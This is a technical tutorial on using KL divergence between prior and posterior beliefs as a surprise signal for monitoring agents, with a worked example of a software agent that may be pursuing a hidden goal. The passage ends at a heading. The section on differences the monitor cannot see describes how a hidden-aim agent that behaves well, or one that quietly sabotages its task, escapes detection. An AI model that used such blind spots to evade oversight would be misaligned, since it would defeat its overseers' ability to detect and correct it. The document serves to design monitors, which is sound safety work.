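# Measuring how observations change beliefs about an agent: KL divergence between prior and posterior as a monitoring signal

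## How an observer keeps beliefs about an agent

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes someone's beliefs. In monitoring, a person or program observes an agent, such as a driver, a robot, a piece of software or an AI model, and forms beliefs about what it is doing. The agent's aims are hidden, so the observer relies on its behaviour. The observer lists several explanations of how the agent might behave, gives each a probability, revises the probabilities after every action and records the size of the revision as a score. The score is zero if the action leaves the probabilities unchanged. A high score means the observer learned something about the agent, so that moment may be worth a closer look.

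The usual measure of the revision is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it to statistics in 1951, and researchers have used it to measure surprise since 2002.

### Candidate models

An observer can learn how an unfamiliar agent behaves by assuming that it behaves in one of several known ways and working out which. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes this method as type-based reasoning. It is quicker than starting from nothing and tallying what the agent does in each situation, which takes many observations. Each type, or candidate model, is a complete description of behaviour that gives a probability for every action open to the agent, based on the history of the interaction so far.

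Game theorists studied the idea first, starting with John Harsanyi's 1967 work on games in which every player holds beliefs about the other players' types. AI researchers later applied it to machines that must work with unfamiliar agents without prior coordination. In that research, the observer is usually also a player and uses its beliefs to plan its moves, whereas a monitor needs only the beliefs and a record of how they change. The method is attractive for both uses because, if the true type or one close enough to it is on the list, the beliefs can often identify it after only a few observations.

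Take a software agent with a task to do, on a computer that also holds files unrelated to the task. At each step the agent either reads one of those files (an "outside read") or does something ordinary. The observer keeps three candidate models:

- Model A: the agent does its task. It makes an outside read with probability 0.02 at each step, through the odd slip.
- Model B: the agent is careless. The probability is 0.2.
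- Model C: the agent pursues another goal. The probability is 0.6.

An ordinary step therefore has probability 0.98 under Model A, 0.8 under Model B and 0.4 under Model C. The three probabilities of an outside read need not add up to one, because each assumes a different model is true. The observer also assigns a probability to each model being true, and these must add up to one. The starting prior, before the observer has seen anything, is 0.90 for Model A, 0.08 for Model B and 0.02 for Model C. All these numbers are invented, and the agent is simpler than any real one, because its habits do not change with what happened in earlier steps.

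### Bayes' rule

Suppose the first thing the observer sees is an outside read. Each candidate model had given that event some probability, and this probability is the model's likelihood. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

P(M | x) = P(x | M) × P(M) / P(x)

Here M is a candidate model and x is the observation. P(M) is the prior, P(x | M) is the likelihood, and P(M | x), which reads "the probability of M given x", is the posterior. The denominator is the probability that the observer, still undecided between the models, gave to x in advance:

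P(x) = Σ P(x | M) × P(M)

The sign Σ means the sum over all the candidate models. A model gains probability when it gave the observation a higher probability than the models did on average, weighted by their priors, and loses probability when it gave a lower one.

For the outside read, the sum is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.018 + 0.016 + 0.012 = 0.046, so the observer expected an outside read about once every 22 steps. Dividing each product by 0.046 gives posterior probabilities of 0.391 for Model A, 0.348 for Model B and 0.261 for Model C.

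Model A has lost more than half its probability but is still the most probable model. Model C is about thirteen times as probable as it was. The odds of Model C against Model A started at 1 to 45. The outside read was thirty times as probable under Model C as under Model A, so the new odds are 30 to 45, or 2 to 3.

The standard justification for revising beliefs with Bayes' rule, which Baldi (2002) cites in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, is that under a small set of reasonable axioms, degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability, including Bayes' rule. Because the rule multiplies each prior by a likelihood, a candidate model with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the agent does.

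### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

The next three quantities all use the logarithm of a probability. If the logarithm is base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the information from one fair coin toss.

Surprisal belongs to a single observation:

surprisal of x = log₂ (1 / P(x)) = −log₂ P(x)

Surprisal is zero for an event the observer was sure of and grows as the event becomes less probable. The outside read, with probability 0.046, has a surprisal of 4.44 bits, while an ordinary step, with probability 0.954, has 0.07 bits. Surprisal depends only on how improbable the observation was, so it doesn't measure whether the observation changed the observer's beliefs.

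Entropy belongs to a whole set of beliefs:

H = Σ P(M) × log₂ (1 / P(M))

This is the average surprisal the observer should expect on learning which candidate model is true, so it measures how undecided the observer is. Claude Shannon derived the formula from a few requirements, which Commenges (2015) lists in *Information Theory and Statistics*. The measure should never be negative, and for a given number of options it should be highest when all are equally probable. It should also add up over stages, so that learning that a die came up even and then learning the number gives as much information in total as learning the number straight away.

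With three candidate models, the entropy can be at most 1.58 bits. It is 0.54 bits under the starting prior, because the observer is fairly confident in Model A, and 1.57 bits after the outside read. The observer has learned something important but is less certain than before. Commenges gives the example of an airline passenger who finds out that an engine is on fire. The passenger's probability of a crash rises from almost zero to one half, where uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is greatest. Entropy measures how uncertain the observer is at a given time, so a monitor also needs to measure how far the observer's beliefs have moved.

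KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, over the same options:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(i) × log₂ (P(i) / Q(i))

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average, weighted by P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each option's probability under P to its probability under Q. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, interprets it as the average extra surprisal for an observer who believes Q, compared with one who believes P, when P is correct. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are identical (Gibbs' inequality). Swapping P and Q generally changes the answer, which is one reason it is called a divergence rather than a distance.

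Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence with the posterior in first place and the prior in second:

Bayesian surprise = KL(posterior || prior) = Σ P(M | x) × log₂ (P(M | x) / P(M))

Levine interprets the KL divergence between prior and posterior as the expected loss of accuracy from keeping the old beliefs if the new ones are right.

| Candidate model | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | log₂ (posterior / prior) | Contribution in bits |
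|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: does its task | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.391 | −1.20 | −0.470 |
| B: careless | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.348 | 2.12 | 0.737 |
| C: pursues another goal | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.261 | 3.71 | 0.967 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.046 | 1 | | 1.234 |

The outside read produced 1.23 bits of Bayesian surprise. The second column from the right is in "wows", the term Itti and Baldi use in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* for a doubling of one model's probability. Model C gained 3.7 wows and Model A lost 1.2. One model's contribution to the total can be negative, as Model A's is here, but the total cannot. Model C contributes the most, even though it is still the least probable of the three, because its probability changed by the largest factor.

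### The monitoring loop

A monitor repeats the same calculation for every observation:

1. Predict. Combine the candidate models' probabilities, using the current prior as weights, into a forecast of what the agent will do next.
2. Observe what the agent does.
3. Update the probabilities of the candidate models by Bayes' rule.
4. Compute KL(posterior || prior) and record it, together with the posterior.
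5. Let the posterior become the prior for the next observation, and go back to the first step.

Most passes through the loop barely change the observer's beliefs. Suppose the agent's first step had been an ordinary one. The products of prior and likelihood are then 0.882 for Model A, 0.064 for Model B and 0.008 for Model C, which add up to 0.954. The posterior is 0.925, 0.067 and 0.008. The contributions to the surprise are 0.036, −0.017 and −0.011 bits, and their sum is 0.008 bits. The outside read produced roughly 150 times as much surprise as this ordinary step. The surprise is useful as a signal because it stays near zero while the agent behaves as expected and rises sharply when an action separates the candidate models.

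The last step of the loop lets earlier observations affect how the observer responds to later ones. After an ordinary step, the observer's forecast probability of an outside read drops from 0.046 to 0.037. After an outside read, it rises to 0.234, so a second one would be much less surprising. The surprise from the same event also depends on when it occurs. An ordinary step scores 0.008 bits at the start but 0.073 bits right after an outside read, because the observer then has a good deal of suspicion for the step to undo.

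The order of events affects the KL readings but not the observer's final beliefs. After one outside read and one ordinary step, in either order, the observer assigns a probability of 0.501 to Model A, 0.363 to Model B and 0.136 to Model C. If the outside read comes first, the readings are 1.23 bits for the read and 0.07 bits for the step. If the ordinary step comes first, they are 0.008 bits for the step and 0.99 bits for the read. Each reading measures the change from the beliefs the observer held just before that event, so the total of a day's readings depends on their order and shouldn't be treated as the amount of evidence the day produced.

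Levine gives a more general form of the loop, in which the observer tracks a hidden state that may change between observations. In the prediction step, the observer adjusts its old beliefs using a rule for how the state tends to change, and then it updates them on the new data. The running example doesn't need this adjustment because the true candidate model never changes. Levine also points out that the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over every possibility, so an observer facing a huge number of possibilities has to settle for an approximate posterior. The running example avoids this problem because it has only three candidate models.

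Engineers are now proposing loops of this kind for deployed AI systems. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a monitor that predicts how a system will interact with its surroundings, measures the discrepancy between the prediction and what happens, infers which hidden source of risk might explain it (the data, the hardware or the model itself), and learns from the result. They call the discrepancy stage "Surprise", by which they mean a failed prediction, so it is closer to surprisal than to KL(posterior || prior). Beliefs change in the next stage, when the monitor infers the source of risk. Anyone comparing monitoring schemes therefore has to check which quantity "surprise" refers to in each.

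### Lindley's experiments and Baldi's surprise

The statistician Dennis Lindley was the first to measure learning in this way. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), he built on Shannon's work to measure how much an experiment can teach. His measure is the fall in entropy from the prior over an unknown quantity to the posterior, averaged over all the results the experiment might produce. He intended it for research that aims to gain knowledge about the world rather than to inform a particular decision.

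The measure has to be an average because a particular result can raise the entropy, as the outside read does. On average, entropy cannot rise, and its average fall equals the average KL divergence from prior to posterior. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) presents the measure under its modern name, expected information gain, and notes that it is zero only when the observation and the unknown quantity are independent. In the running example, that would mean all the candidate models give the same probability to an outside read, so watching for one would not help the observer distinguish between them.

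The equality is easy to check on the software agent. An ordinary step has probability 0.954 and lowers the entropy by 0.117 bits. An outside read has probability 0.046 and raises it by 1.024 bits. The average fall, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.065 bits. The Bayesian surprise is 0.008 bits for an ordinary step and 1.234 bits for an outside read, and its weighted average is also 0.065 bits. The observer can therefore expect to learn very little from any one step. Nearly nine tenths of the average surprise comes from the outside read, which the observer expects only once in 22 steps.

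Lindley's number helps someone decide whether an experiment is worth running. Monitoring also requires a number for the observation that has just come in, which Baldi supplied. He objected that Shannon's information doesn't depend on who receives the data. The genome of the AIDS virus, a string of about 10,000 letters, means a great deal to a virologist but nothing to most other people, and a measure that depends only on the string's probability cannot capture that difference. Baldi instead measured how the data change the receiver's beliefs. His measure, called surprise, averages over possible models for fixed data, whereas Shannon's entropy averages over possible data for a fixed model.

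Baldi wrote the divergence with the prior first. In their later joint work, Itti and Baldi put the posterior first, as in the formula above, and the two versions give different numbers. They tested the measure on where people look while watching video, but they considered it entirely general, and their suggested uses included finding "surprising agents in crowds". *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), a paper on unexpected events in autonomous systems, still gives the KL divergence between prior and posterior as the canonical form of Bayesian surprise, then criticises it.

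Itti and Baldi also insisted that surprise is relative to the observer, and the running example supports this. A second observer who already distrusts the software agent might start with 0.2 on Model A, 0.2 on Model B and 0.6 on Model C. The same outside read moves this observer's beliefs by only 0.37 bits, less than a third of the first observer's 1.23, although the second observer ends up far more convinced that the agent is pursuing another goal, with 0.89 on Model C against the first observer's 0.26.

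## Where the candidate models and their likelihoods come from

The running example used invented likelihoods, but a real monitor needs a source for them. An expert can write down whole behaviours, or a program can learn them from records. The observer can instead name some goals and work out what an agent with each goal would probably do. More recently, researchers have asked language models for the probabilities. Bayes' rule and the KL divergence work the same way in every case, and they can't correct a bad likelihood.

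### Behaviours written by hand or learned

In type-based reasoning, the candidate models can be programs of any kind. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, say that experts can write these programs from experience, software can generate them from a task description, and machine learning can extract them from old records. For the software agent, an engineer might guess that a careless agent makes an outside read one step in five, or estimate the rate from the logs of agents known to be careless.

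In their own experiments, they generated the types automatically. Some were "leader" programs that follow a pattern of moves and punish a partner who breaks it. Others were decision trees and small neural networks produced by simulated evolution. The evolutionary process rewarded programs partly for differing from the rest of their pool, because otherwise they tended to become nearly identical. A type may also be a learner, as *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* points out, so a single type can adapt to the agent during the interaction.

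Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), computes a posterior over the types from the actions seen so far. It then weights each possible future by the posterior and by the types' predictions, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

### Three ways to turn evidence into a posterior

Even with the types fixed, the observer has to decide how to combine the evidence from many steps. Albrecht and colleagues compare three formulas.

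The product posterior multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions under each type, which is ordinary Bayesian updating, as in the monitoring loop. If the agent has one fixed type and every type on the list starts with a probability above zero, the observer's predictions eventually become as good as if it knew the true type. This guarantee fails when the agent keeps changing type. Suppose an agent becomes "always A" or "always B" at random before each move. Once both actions have occurred, each has probability zero under one of the types, so both products are zero and the posterior is undefined.

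The running example can't break down in that way, because none of its likelihoods is zero, but it can mislead. An agent that follows Model A or Model C with equal probability at each step makes outside reads 31% of the time. The product posterior then settles on Model B, the careless agent, even though the agent never followed Model B, because 0.2 fits that rate better than 0.02 or 0.6.

The sum posterior adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them, so one failed prediction can't eliminate a type. It is meant for agents whose type changes at random. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) connects such agents with defective agents and with human behaviour. In the example with "always A" and "always B", the sum posterior learns the correct half-and-half split. But it can go wrong in much simpler cases. If the agent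 always plays A and the candidates are "always A" and "A or B on a coin toss", the product posterior converges to the truth, while the sum posterior converges to two thirds on "always A" and one third on the coin toss.

Starting from equal probabilities, the sum posterior is sure to converge to the true shares if two averages shrink to zero over time: overlap, the extent to which different types choose the same actions, and stochasticity, the amount of randomness in their choices. A learning agent that experiments less and less may eventually meet the second condition. The three models of the software agent meet neither, since each allows both kinds of step at random. After ten steps, six of them outside reads, the product posterior gives Model C a probability of 0.92, while the sum posterior gives it 0.03 and leaves Model A at 0.89. If the agent keeps reading at that rate, the sum posterior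 stays there indefinitely, so using it for this monitor would be a serious mistake.

The correlated posterior is for several agents whose types depend on each other. Suppose two agents are each "always A" or "always B", but never the same type at the same time. The sum posterior treats them separately and ends up giving each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, so the observer never learns that the agents always differ. The correlated posterior adds up evidence for whole combinations and learns the pattern, under the same two conditions as the sum posterior. However, it needs a probability for every combination. For ten agents with three types each, that means 59,049 joint probabilities instead of 30 separate ones.

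### How much the starting prior matters

Albrecht and colleagues also tested whether the starting prior affects results in the long run. In 78 two-player games with two actions each, they compared ten ways of setting the prior, including equal probabilities, random ones and several based on the payoff each type would offer. HBA always had ten candidate types, which included the true type in games against one of the generated types.

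HBA often found the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within twenty, but its long-run payoffs still differed significantly between priors. The proposed explanation is that a different prior can lead to a different opening move, and the other player's response to that move can permanently change the course of play. Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the prior's effect and sometimes increased it. Priors built on a particular payoff had consistent effects across many games, whereas the random prior was not consistently better or worse than one that gave every type equal probability.

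A monitor that only watches doesn't influence the agent, so it avoids this problem, at least until its alarms lead someone to intervene. But a low starting prior still delays the monitor in recognizing the right model. If the software agent really follows Model C, each step shifts the odds of Model C against Model A by 2.4 bits on average. The starting prior put Model C 5.5 bits behind, so catching up takes two or three steps. With a starting prior of one in a million, it would take about eight. Because the models are so distinct, the evidence quickly overcomes even an extreme prior, provided it isn't zero.

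### Deriving likelihoods from goals

Writing out the full behaviour for every possible goal is laborious. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) avoided this by assuming that agents tend to act rationally towards their goals within the limits of their surroundings. They built a model that generates actions from goals, then used Bayes' rule to infer goals from observed actions. This approach is usually called inverse planning, after their later paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). The observer has to supply only the possible goals and a description of the surroundings, and the planning model computes how likely each action is under each goal.

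Real agents make mistakes, so the observer needs a probability for every action and not only for the best one. The usual choice is the softmax formula:

P(a | s, G) = exp(β × V(a, s, G)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′, s, G))

Here s is the agent's situation, G is its goal, and V is the value of taking action a in that situation, given that goal. The sum runs over all available actions a′. The non-negative parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it almost always takes the best action. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, so the formula predicts mistakes mostly where the options are nearly equally good.

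In a simple example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, three steps from the door at each end. The observer gives each door a probability of one half of being the agent's goal. The value of an action is minus the length of the shortest trip to the goal that begins with it. If the goal is the right-hand door, a step to the right begins a trip of three steps and a step to the left begins one of five, so the values differ by 2. With β = 1, the agent steps right with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.881 if it wants the right-hand door, and with probability 0.119 if it wants the left-hand one.

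The agent steps right. The posterior for the right-hand door becomes 0.881, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.47 bits. A second step to the right raises the probability to 0.982 and scores only 0.11 bits. If the agent turns back instead, the probabilities return to one half each and the surprise is 0.63 bits. These readings depend heavily on β:

| β | Probability of a step towards the goal | Surprise at the first step, in bits | Surprise if the agent then turns back, in bits |
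|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 3.33 |

The choice of β therefore also determines how sensitive the monitor is. If β is too high, the observer can mistake one careless turn for a change of goal, and if it is too low, the agent can walk most of the way to a door before the observer is sure that the door is its goal.

Under softmax, Models A and B could also share a goal. With two options, Model A's probability of 0.02 for the outside read means that β times the difference in value is 3.9, and Model B's probability of 0.2 means that it is 1.4. Model B could therefore be Model A with β cut to a little over a third of its value, so that the agent has the same goal but chooses the better option less reliably. Model C slightly favours the outside read, so it needs different values and therefore a different goal.

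Softmax covers only one kind of mistake, the random slip. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that, with a few exceptions, models of this family share this limit and pay little attention to mistaken goals or plans. An agent that carefully carries out a bad plan makes the same error at every step, so an observer who expects only random slips may conclude that it has a different goal. Mistaken beliefs are easier to include. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) gives the example of someone who walks to the office kitchen with an empty mug, not knowing that the coffee has run out. The observer can explain the walk if the candidate models include "wants coffee and thinks there is some".

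Each such addition makes the list longer, because every possible belief has to be paired with every possible goal, and the observer soon has to settle for an approximate posterior. Pöppel and Kopp tested how much of this detail an observer needs. They asked people to steer a figure through mazes. Some people could see the whole maze and its single exit. Others were uncertain about the path, or had four possible exits whose colours stayed hidden until the figure had a clear line of sight. A full model of everything the person might want and believe took a great deal of computation and was not always accurate. Switching between simple specialised models took less computation and predicted the moves better. This favours a short list of well-chosen models for a monitor that must keep up with an agent in real time.

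Goal recognition, a neighbouring field, gets its probabilities from plans. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) builds on an approach in which a goal is more probable if the observed actions fit an optimal or nearly optimal plan for reaching it. In one version of the paper's own model, the observer keeps a sample of complete courses of action. The probability of a goal is the share of courses ending at that goal among those still compatible with the agent's actions. The paper uses this idea to speed up planning software. By its convention, a course outside the sample has zero probability of being aimed at the goal, so a monitor that copied the convention would miss an agent taking an unsampled route to a forbidden goal.

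### Likelihoods from a language model

Inverse planning needs someone to list the goals and assign values to the actions, which is feasible in a corridor but hard in an office. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, gave both jobs to a language model. Their method, LAIP, works as follows:

1. The language model writes a list of hypotheses about the agent's preferences. It can also supply the starting prior.
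2. At each step, it receives a description of the agent's situation, including what the agent can and can't see.
3. For each hypothesis, it reasons from the agent's point of view and gives a probability to each possible action.
4. The agent acts.
5. A program computes the posterior by Bayes' rule.

The first test of LAIP involved a person choosing between three restaurants. The person walks past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, gets close enough to see whether it is open, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the person probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it was open, the person probably has no firm preference. With GPT-4o as the language model and 20 equally probable hypotheses, LAIP gave the "Japanese first, Chinese second" hypothesis a posterior probability of 48.4% when the restaurant was closed and 0.3% when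 it was open. When asked directly for the posterior, GPT-4o gave 1.2% and 1.9% respectively.

Gelpí and colleagues also measured how much the beliefs changed at each step, which makes this a small test of belief change as a signal. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. They correctly predicted that the largest change would come at the turn, the most informative moment of the walk. With the restaurant closed, the change at the turn was 0.191, and the next largest was 0.076. With the restaurant open, the figures were 0.169 and 0.075.

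A second study used ten different walks. It compared the posteriors of seven language models with those of an ideal observer whose likelihoods came from an explicit formula. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Language model | LAIP, posterior by formula | LAIP, posterior by the language model | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.971 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.960 | 0.923 | −0.099 |
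| LLaMA 3-70B | 0.742 | 0.521 | −0.099 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.680 | −0.056 | not tested |
| Mixtral | 0.639 | 0.242 | 0.056 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.620 | −0.019 | −0.151 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.546 | 0.299 | −0.110 |

Most of the benefit came from splitting the problem up and asking about one hypothesis at a time. Computing the posterior by formula made little difference for GPT-4o, but the method needed it to work with GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2. All these language models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence about this way of dividing the work than about what current systems can do.

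On MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people looking for objects in an apartment, LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% of the goal questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for humans. Its accuracy varied by question type. LAIP scored 80.4% on questions where the person's belief had just changed, compared with 65.0% for humans, but 46.6% on another type where an earlier inverse-planning system had scored 68.0%.

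The last test had no fixed list of actions. An observer called Carol watches her colleague Alice choose food on four occasions. On three of them, circumstances such as illness or distance from the right restaurants keep Alice from eating what she likes. The language model generates six possible actions for each scene, and the program compares each with what Alice did by similarity of wording. LAIP assigned a probability of 37.1% to Alice's true favourites, Thai and Indian food, against 4.7% for direct questioning, which mostly gave plain food as her preference. In monitoring too, an action that circumstances would have forced on any agent should hardly change the observer's beliefs.

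The method needs a separate call to the language model for every hypothesis at every step, which takes a lot of compute. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which updating can then entrench.

### Do language models update as Bayes' rule demands?

A language model that supplies the likelihoods could also do the updating. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this would work, using language models with up to about 14 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. It measured the probabilities that the models gave to short texts, such as a favourite novelist's name before and after a remark about reading tastes. It then compared the actual change in the odds between two names with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods.

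The actual and required changes were correlated in every language model, from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5, and agreement tended to be better in larger models. But the actual changes were too small in every model. The slope of actual against required change, which should be 1, was between about 0.30 and 0.48 for the models the researchers tabulated. They don't know why, but they suspect it has to do with how improbable their pieces of evidence were.

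Updating of this kind would weaken the signal from a surprise monitor. Suppose an observer moves the log odds by only 0.48 of the proper amount after the first outside read. The probability of model C then rises to 0.08 instead of 0.26, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.19 bits instead of 1.23, a reduction of more than four fifths.

Overconfidence causes a different problem, because a single likelihood of zero permanently removes a candidate model from a monitor. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats psychological experiments with GPT-4o and Claude, and compares their stated posteriors with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. The stated and implied posteriors differed significantly, though both models did the task accurately overall. In one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that one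 of the two likelihoods was zero.

Training can bring a language model's recommendations closer to those of an ideal Bayesian assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues studied versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer from earlier choices. A version trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant matched its recommendations 84% of the time, and a version trained on the user's true choices matched them 69% of the time. The untrained version matched them only slightly more often than the one in three expected by chance.

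Language models do better in the most recent results. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested them on invented worlds of protein classes, where the correct posterior is known and no model could have memorised it. They scored each answer by its KL divergence from that posterior. The language models violated Bayes' rule when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Modern language models that reasoned step by step computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

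Updating is therefore no longer the weak point for a strong language model with room to reason, and a monitor with a short list of candidate models can calculate the posterior with Bayes' rule. The likelihoods are harder to trust. In the protein worlds, the experimenters set the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, but there is no known probability that an agent with a hidden goal would open an unrelated file.

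### Differences the monitor can't see

A monitor can distinguish two candidate models only if they assign different probabilities to some observation, wherever those probabilities come from. Suppose the observer splits Model A in two. Under Model A1 the agent does its task because it has no other aim, and under Model A2 it has another aim but behaves perfectly for now. Both give an outside read a probability of 0.02. If A1 starts at 0.89 and A2 at 0.01, every observation multiplies both by the same factor, so the odds between them stay at 89 to 1. After the first outside read, their probabilities are 0.387 and 0.004. Adding the possibility of another aim leaves the surprise at 1.23 bits, because two models with the same ratio of posterior to prior contribute as much as one model with their combined probability.

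Some models make different predictions only in situations that may never arise. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types of player that both cooperate as long as their partner does. When the partner defects, one type turns hostile for good with probability 0.1, the other with probability 0.5. If the partner defects once and the player turns hostile, the probability of the second type rises from one half to five sixths, a KL divergence of 0.35 bits. Both types then stay hostile, so the observer predicts every later move correctly but learns nothing more about which type it faces. HBA can choose its own moves partly for what they will reveal, but a passive monitor has to wait for the agent to meet a situation in which the models' predictions differ.

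The observer can distinguish models that differ slightly, but this takes many more steps. If Model A's rate of outside reads is correct, the observer needs about three steps on average to gain ten-to-one evidence against Model C, and about 1,200 to gain the same evidence against a model with a rate of 0.03.

How the observer records actions also limits what the monitor can detect. The software agent's observer labels every step "outside read" or "ordinary". If the agent quietly spoils its own task without opening an unrelated file, each step counts as ordinary and makes Model A more probable. Albrecht and colleagues also developed a statistical test of whether any type on the list is correct. The test can reveal a poor fit, but only in the features of behaviour that someone has chosen to record.

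## Why KL divergence, and in which direction

Once the observer has settled the likelihoods, Bayes' rule fixes the posterior, but the observer still has to choose among many formulas for measuring the change from the prior. The standard argument for KL divergence is that it is the only formula with a certain short list of reasonable properties, and mathematicians have proved several theorems showing this. However, the theorems depend mainly on one property that a critic can reasonably reject. The observer must also choose whether the prior or the posterior comes first in the formula, which matters more for monitoring than the literature suggests.

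### What a measure of belief change should satisfy

Anyone who builds a monitor can ask four things of the measure:

- It should be zero when the posterior equals the prior.
- It should never be negative, because beliefs can't move by less than nothing.
- It should not depend on how the observer names or parameterises the candidate models.
- It should add up when the observer splits a question into parts. Mathematicians call this the chain rule.

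The third requirement is trivial for a list of three models, where it only means that calling Model B "Model C" changes nothing. It matters more when the models form a continuous range. An observer could describe an agent by its rate of outside reads, such as 0.2, or by the equivalent odds of 1 to 4. Switching from rates to odds multiplies the prior and posterior densities at each point by the same factor. KL divergence uses only the ratio of the two densities, so the factor cancels.

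The chain rule is easiest to see on the outside read. The observer can ask "A or not A?" and then, if the answer is "not A", ask "B or C?":

KL(posterior || prior) = KL for "A or not A" + P(not A | x) × KL for "B or C"

For "A or not A", the probabilities go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.391 and 0.609, a divergence of 1.116 bits. For "B or C", the observer assumes that Model A is false, which rescales the prior from 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.8 and 0.2. The rescaled posterior is 0.571 and 0.429, a divergence of 0.194 bits. This question only arises if Model A is false, which has posterior probability 0.609, so we multiply the divergence by 0.609 to get a contribution of 0.118 bits. The total is 1.234 bits, as before. Starting with "C or not C" gives contributions of 0.666 and 0.568 bits, with the same total.

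The rule lets an engineer who cares only whether the agent is doing its task record the 1.116 bits and drop the rest. It also explains that splitting Model A into A1 and A2 left the surprise unchanged because the added distinction between A1 and A2 contributes zero bits.

### The uniqueness theorems

The physicist Arthur Hobson published one of the first theorems characterising KL divergence in 1969. He assumed that a measure of the change from prior to posterior stays the same when the outcomes are relabelled, is zero when nothing changes, obeys the chain rule and varies continuously with both sets of probabilities. He also added a monotonicity condition on when the measure must rise or fall. Every measure that meets these conditions is KL divergence multiplied by a constant, which only sets the unit.

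Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy* ("relative entropy" is another name for KL divergence), reached the same conclusion from weaker premises. He kept the relabelling, zero and chain rule conditions, dropped monotonicity, and replaced continuity with measurability in the second set of probabilities, a technical condition that excludes only pathological functions. He didn't need to assume that the measure is never negative, because that follows if the constant is positive.

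His proof starts with updates that end in certainty. Let L(α) be the score for becoming certain of something that had probability α. In the running example, an observer can become certain of Model C in one step, from 0.02 to 1, or in two. The first of the two steps rules out Model A, so the observer becomes certain of "not A", which had probability 0.1. The second rules out Model B, so the observer becomes certain of Model C, which had probability 0.2 after the first step. By the chain rule, L(0.02) = L(0.1) + L(0.2). The same argument gives L(αβ) = L(α) + L(β) for any two probabilities α and β, and the only measurable functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm. In bits, the scores in the example are 5.64 = 3.32 + 2.32.

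Most updates don't end in certainty. For these, Leinster calculates one number in two ways, an idea he adapted from Baez and Fritz. There are six combinations of a model and a kind of step, and only three remain possible after the outside read.

1. Ask "what kind of step?" first. The outside read had probability 0.046, so the score is L(0.046), or 4.44 bits. Asking "which model?" then adds nothing, because the models have exactly the probabilities that the observer would have given them on the assumption of an outside read.
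2. Ask "which model?" first. The score is the unknown one, for the move from prior to posterior. Asking "what kind of step?" then adds 5.64 bits under Model A, 2.32 under Model B and 0.74 under Model C. Weighted by the posterior, the average is 3.21 bits.

The order of the questions can't change the total, so the unknown score must be 4.44 − 3.21 = 1.23 bits.

Baez and Fritz (2014), in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy*, had started from a different picture. A measurement gives a coarse answer about a system, and a hypothesis supplies probabilities for the finer details behind each answer. They looked for a measure of the information that an observer gains when the true probabilities replace the ones implied by the hypothesis. Their premises are:

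- The gains from successive measurements add up.
- The gain is zero if the hypothesis was already correct.
- If a coin toss decides which of two measurements to make, the expected gain is the weighted average of the two gains.
- The measure is lower semicontinuous, which means that in the limit of a sequence of cases it may suddenly drop but not jump up.

Again, only multiples of KL divergence qualify. The theorem covers finite lists, and *A categorical characterization of relative entropy on standard Borel spaces* (2017) extends it to the continuous ranges needed for most statistical models.

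### Which premise a critic can reject

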